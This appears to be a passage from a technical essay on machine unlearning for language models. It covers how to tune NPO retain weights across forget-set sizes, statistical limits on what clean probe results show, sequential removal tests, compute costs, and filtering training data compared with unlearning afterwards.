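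### Why two sizes are not enough

The retain weights that Zhang and colleagues used for NPO illustrate the danger of fitting a rule to two points. A weight of 5 passed with 2,000 pairs to forget and a weight of 12 with 3,600. Several rules fit both values perfectly:

| Rule for the retain weight | Prediction for 400 pairs | Prediction for 25,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the number of pairs | −2 | 108 |
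| Power of the number of pairs | 0.5 | 223 |
| Power of the ratio of forget set to retain set | 2.1 | 5, if both sets are equally large |

The predictions for the large set differ by a factor of more than 40. Testing a third size helps to choose between them. Forget quality on the 400-pair set was highest at a weight of about 2, which rules out the straight line, counts against the power law in the number of pairs, and agrees well with the ratio.

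The agreement could be luck, because 5 and 12 worked but nobody showed that they were the best values. It's still a good reason to keep the retain set fixed during a sweep, or to vary its size separately.

### Thresholds and the number of probes

The developer should write down the pass marks before the first run: how far general ability may fall, how far each neighbouring subject may fall, and how often the model may still give a hazardous answer. A sweep involves many runs, so some bad settings may pass by chance. If each of 27 bad settings has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 75% chance that at least one will pass. The winning setting therefore needs a second test with new questions and new seeds.

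The number of test questions, or probes, limits what a clean result can establish. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent probes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Probes, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Items out of 25,600 |
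|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | about 1,850 |
| 400 | 0.75% | about 190 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 26 |

Even after a perfect score on TOFU's smallest forget set, nearly two thousand items could survive in the large corpus. One failure in 400 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.75% to about 1.2%.

These figures assume that the probes are a random sample of the corpus, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten probes. The limit also applies only to the whole corpus, not to each topic. Spreading 3,000 probes over 64 topics leaves about 47 for each, so a topic with no failures could still have a failure rate of 6%. Showing that every topic is below 1% would take 299 probes per topic without a failure, or about 19,000 in all.

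A low success rate also means little against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Random probes measure how complete the removal is, so a developer needs separate adversarial tests to measure how well it resists attack.

### Replaying later requests

If the targeted data will keep growing, a sequence of removals is a better test than a single large one. A developer who expects one request a month for a year can run twelve removals in a row, in the likely order and at the likely sizes, and apply the same pass criteria after each. A test that stopped after two requests would have missed the contrastive weight that failed at the third. Repeating the sequence in a different order would show whether the order of topics affects the result.

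Real requests won't match the trial run exactly, so the developer also needs to be able to restore the original model. BLADE makes this easy because switching off its adapters restores the original. With methods that change the weights themselves, the developer has to store a separate copy. Either way, the original still contains everything the removal was meant to eliminate, so it needs protection. A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so for an open model all of these tests have to come before release.

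### Costs, and the case for filtering first

Sweeping settings on smaller subsets takes less compute than tuning at full size. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, and one run on 400 items takes one unit of compute, then trying 27 settings on all 25,600 items would take $27 \times 64 = 1{,}728$ units. A sweep with 27 settings at 400 items, nine at 1,600 and five at 6,400 takes 143 units. The test at 12,800 adds 32 and the final removal 64, for a total of 239.

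Toufikuzzaman and colleagues took about 24 minutes to remove 400 pairs from a three-billion-parameter Llama using NPO on one H100 processor. At that rate, the sweep would take about 95 hours and full-size tuning about 690, not counting repeats with other seeds. A laboratory could tune a model this small at full size, and probably should, since that avoids extrapolation. The sweep makes more sense for much larger models, or when the corpus will keep growing and the developer wants to know how long the settings will keep working.

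A stronger objection is that filtering hazardous text out of the training data is safer than removing knowledge afterwards, because a model that never learned the material has nothing to recover. There is good evidence for part of this. When Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set, many regained the facts faster than a model that had never seen them could learn them. BLADE and PDU also did worse after one more pass over the forgotten data, and a few training steps on a handful of images restored much of a class that UnAct or SSD had suppressed.

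But filtering has the same problem with scale, because developers also have to choose a filter's threshold, probably on a small labelled sample. When hazards are rare, most of the documents the filter flags can be harmless. Filtering also can't help with a hazard that someone recognises only after training. For known hazards, it still seems the better first step. It leaves less to unlearn, but most of what remains is material the filter missed, so a benchmark of obvious examples may be a poor place to tune the unlearning settings.
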